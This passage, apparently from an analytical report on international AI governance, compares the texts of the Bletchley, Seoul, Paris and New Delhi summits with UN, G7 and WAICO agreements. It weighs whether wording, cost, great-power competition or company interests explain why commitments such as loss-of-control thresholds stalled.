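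The British and American safety institutes survived under new names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American center has continued to test models, and Brookings reported in March 2026 that it still convenes the international network.

According to a civil-society tracker cited by the ITU, six of the 16 companies had fully met their commitments by the February 2025 deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Twelve companies published or updated safety plans during 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

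The governments' thresholds did not survive, perhaps for organisational reasons. The report has a secretariat, the institutes have budgets, and each company can write its own plan, but the thresholds depended on the next host pursuing a plan among ministers. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) identified this weakness in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo written largely before Paris. They wrote that the series relied heavily on the host to secure commitments, and that later hosts might know less about the safety of advanced AI than the first ones had. They recommended a small permanent team and a core track on advanced AI for the countries and companies that lead in it. These changes might have preserved the thresholds, but most developing countries would have had no place in the core track.

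### The same countries with different words

If wording decides which measures governments support, the same governments should support different measures when the wording changes. The Seoul and Paris statements come close to testing this. Of the 27 countries in the Seoul ministerial statement, 21 also signed in Paris less than nine months later. Those 21 went from planning thresholds to noting commitments made by others, so new members can't fully explain the change.

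Several other things also changed, including the American government. The Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit, but France had chosen a new emphasis before then. The ministers in Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, when Joe Biden was still running for re-election. France also had its own reasons. President Macron used the summit to announce 109 billion euros of private investment in AI in France, and a meeting about how AI might escape control would have been a poor place to attract investors.

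The four summits also test whether China and the United States avoid texts about control. Both countries signed at only two of them, Bletchley and New Delhi. Only one of those two texts mentions the danger of losing control of AI, but neither required either country to do anything.

The American decisions in Paris and New Delhi are the best evidence that wording mattered. Both texts are mostly about development, but the United States refused to sign the Paris statement and signed the New Delhi declaration. In the Paris statement, governments reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's panel and Dialogue, wanted to avoid "market concentration", and tied their plans to the Sustainable Development Goals. The New Delhi declaration names no UN body and promises respect for national sovereignty. The day before its release, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said, "We totally reject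 global governance of AI," according to the Oman Observer. The United States could still sign the declaration because it didn't create any global governance.

The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign in Paris, though Vice President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". If the wording won the American signature a year later, the words that mattered were those about who would govern AI. Both texts had dropped loss of control, so that omission can't explain why the United States signed only the second. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American signature as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

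Britain also refused to sign in Paris, "apparently for contrary reasons", as the Law Gazette put it. The government said that the statement did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The statement may therefore have lost Britain's signature by being too weak on risk. But Britain then signed an even weaker text in New Delhi. Downing Street denied following the Americans in Paris, and it may have had other reasons for signing a year later, but its stated objection was a poor guide to that decision.

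Kenya agreed to the texts on control at Bletchley and in Seoul, then spoke for the G77 in the talks on the UN panel and Dialogue. The resulting resolution doesn't mention AI that evades oversight. A government that accepts a sentence in a meeting of 28 countries may have no realistic way to get a bloc of more than 130 to adopt it, even if it wants to.

### The same words with different countries

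The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appears in the Seoul statement, the Paris statement and the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. It came with plans for thresholds and outside evaluation in Seoul, general encouragement to test systems at the UN, and a programme on digital divides in Paris. The phrase alone is therefore a poor guide to what governments will do. Who attended and who hosted seem to have mattered more than the wording.

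The G7 is a useful comparison because it has no developing-country majority to satisfy. France invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies to lunch with the leaders at Évian in June 2026, and the leaders adopted nine declarations. Their most detailed commitments on AI were about children. Ministers had updated the Hiroshima reporting framework a month earlier, but according to Brookings the leaders' texts didn't mention it. None of the commitments Brookings describes requires a licence or sets a risk threshold, and pressure from the G77 to use development language can't explain their absence.

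On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and WAICO's stated aims include AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Guterres attended the ceremony. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Cuba and ten African states to the list. But participants in a Brookings discussion a week later described African participation as thin. They also thought the launch was for show, with no clear commitments, and that China had so far built more capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

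The United States is not a member of WAICO and can't block anything in it. If American opposition were the only obstacle to rules on control, this China-led organisation should be able to adopt some, but nothing in its published aims suggests that it will. The conference that followed the signing produced one action plan on AI cooperation and development and another on ethical governance, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). It is still early to judge, because founding agreements are usually general and the organisation has had less than five months to act.

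The United States has been recruiting partners in much the same way. In June 2026, it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI at a meeting in Washington about securing supplies of chips and minerals. Both powers attract partners by offering technology. A country that proposed restraint instead would be asking its partners to give up technology that its rival was offering. This competition would both produce texts about access and growth and make limits on frontier AI unattractive, without either causing the other.

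### Cost and restriction

The measures can also be sorted by what they demand.

| | Cheap, and restricts nobody | Moves money or restricts companies |
|---|---|---|
| Written in development language | Adopted widely: the resolution on capacity-building, the UN Dialogue, the New Delhi Declaration | Mostly stalled: the Global Fund for AI, mandatory technology transfer |
| Explicit about loss of control | Adopted by some states: the Bletchley Declaration, the *International AI Safety Report* | Stalled or never adopted: thresholds, licensing |

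Roughly, the measures in the left column succeeded and those in the right column failed. If wording had decided the outcome, the top row would have succeeded and the bottom row would have failed. The Global Fund is the clearest example. It was described in strongly sympathetic development language, yet governments reduced it to a request for voluntary financing options. The texts in development language do have more signatories, so wording may affect how widely measures spread when they require little of governments.

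The pattern is limited evidence, because there are only a handful of cases and the hosts chose many of the guests. The Council of Europe's convention also doesn't fit it neatly, since the United States and Britain signed it even though it creates binding duties. But the convention lets its parties decide how to treat private companies and exempts national security, which makes it considerably less demanding. It also shows that governments can agree to binding rules on AI in the language of human rights, which belongs to neither of the two vocabularies.

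The measures in the table are also consistent with company interests. Developers have much more to fear from a licence than from a scientific report. Six of the 16 companies in Seoul fell short of their voluntary promises, and no government could penalise them. Company interests don't as easily explain why Sam Altman and Dario Amodei warned the Security Council about loss of control in September 2026, or why Amodei asked it for common standards. They may well have meant it, though a company also risks little by asking for international rules that its own government is likely to block.

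Scientific uncertainty explains some of the gaps better than others. Nobody can yet say at what amount of computation, or at what test score, a model becomes uncontrollable, so officials would have struggled to write good thresholds. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may be left exposed. The ministers in Seoul acknowledged that they needed more data and planned to draft thresholds anyway. Uncertainty could explain a bad or late draft, but not why the Paris statement doesn't mention the task.

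### How much did the wording change?

American opposition to global governance best explains the lack of binding UN measures since 2025. It explains the earlier period less well, because the Biden administration signed the Seoul texts and those were also voluntary. Competition, cost and company interests explain both periods. Beyond these factors, wording probably had its own effect in two places.

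Wording can affect who signs. The United States signed the New Delhi text but had not signed the Paris one, and the Indian government delayed the New Delhi text's release by a day to collect more signatures. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 endorsements at adoption, and Brookings later put the figure at 91. This is decent evidence that diplomats adjust wording to gain signatures and sometimes succeed, but the signatures did not bring backing for any particular safety measure.

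The wording may also have affected follow-up. The sentence about thresholds in the Seoul statement gave officials a task and a date. Once the Paris statement omitted it, no civil servant had to produce a draft, and anyone who still wanted one had no agreed text to cite. One sentence in the Paris statement could plausibly have kept the work going. But the missing sentence and the missing thresholds both followed from France's decision to hold a different kind of summit, so the published texts can't show whether the omission itself stopped the work. The French organisers' papers might, if they show that someone offered draft thresholds and who turned them down.

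There is less reason to think the wording decided what won backing at the UN. Brookings reports that governments were the only group in the consultation for the Geneva Dialogue to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. Counting ticked boxes is a crude measure, but governments filled in the form months before the co-chairs wrote their summary, so the summary's wording can't have caused their preference.

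The safety institutes are the clearest case of wording that changed while the work continued. Two governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, and the staff kept testing models.
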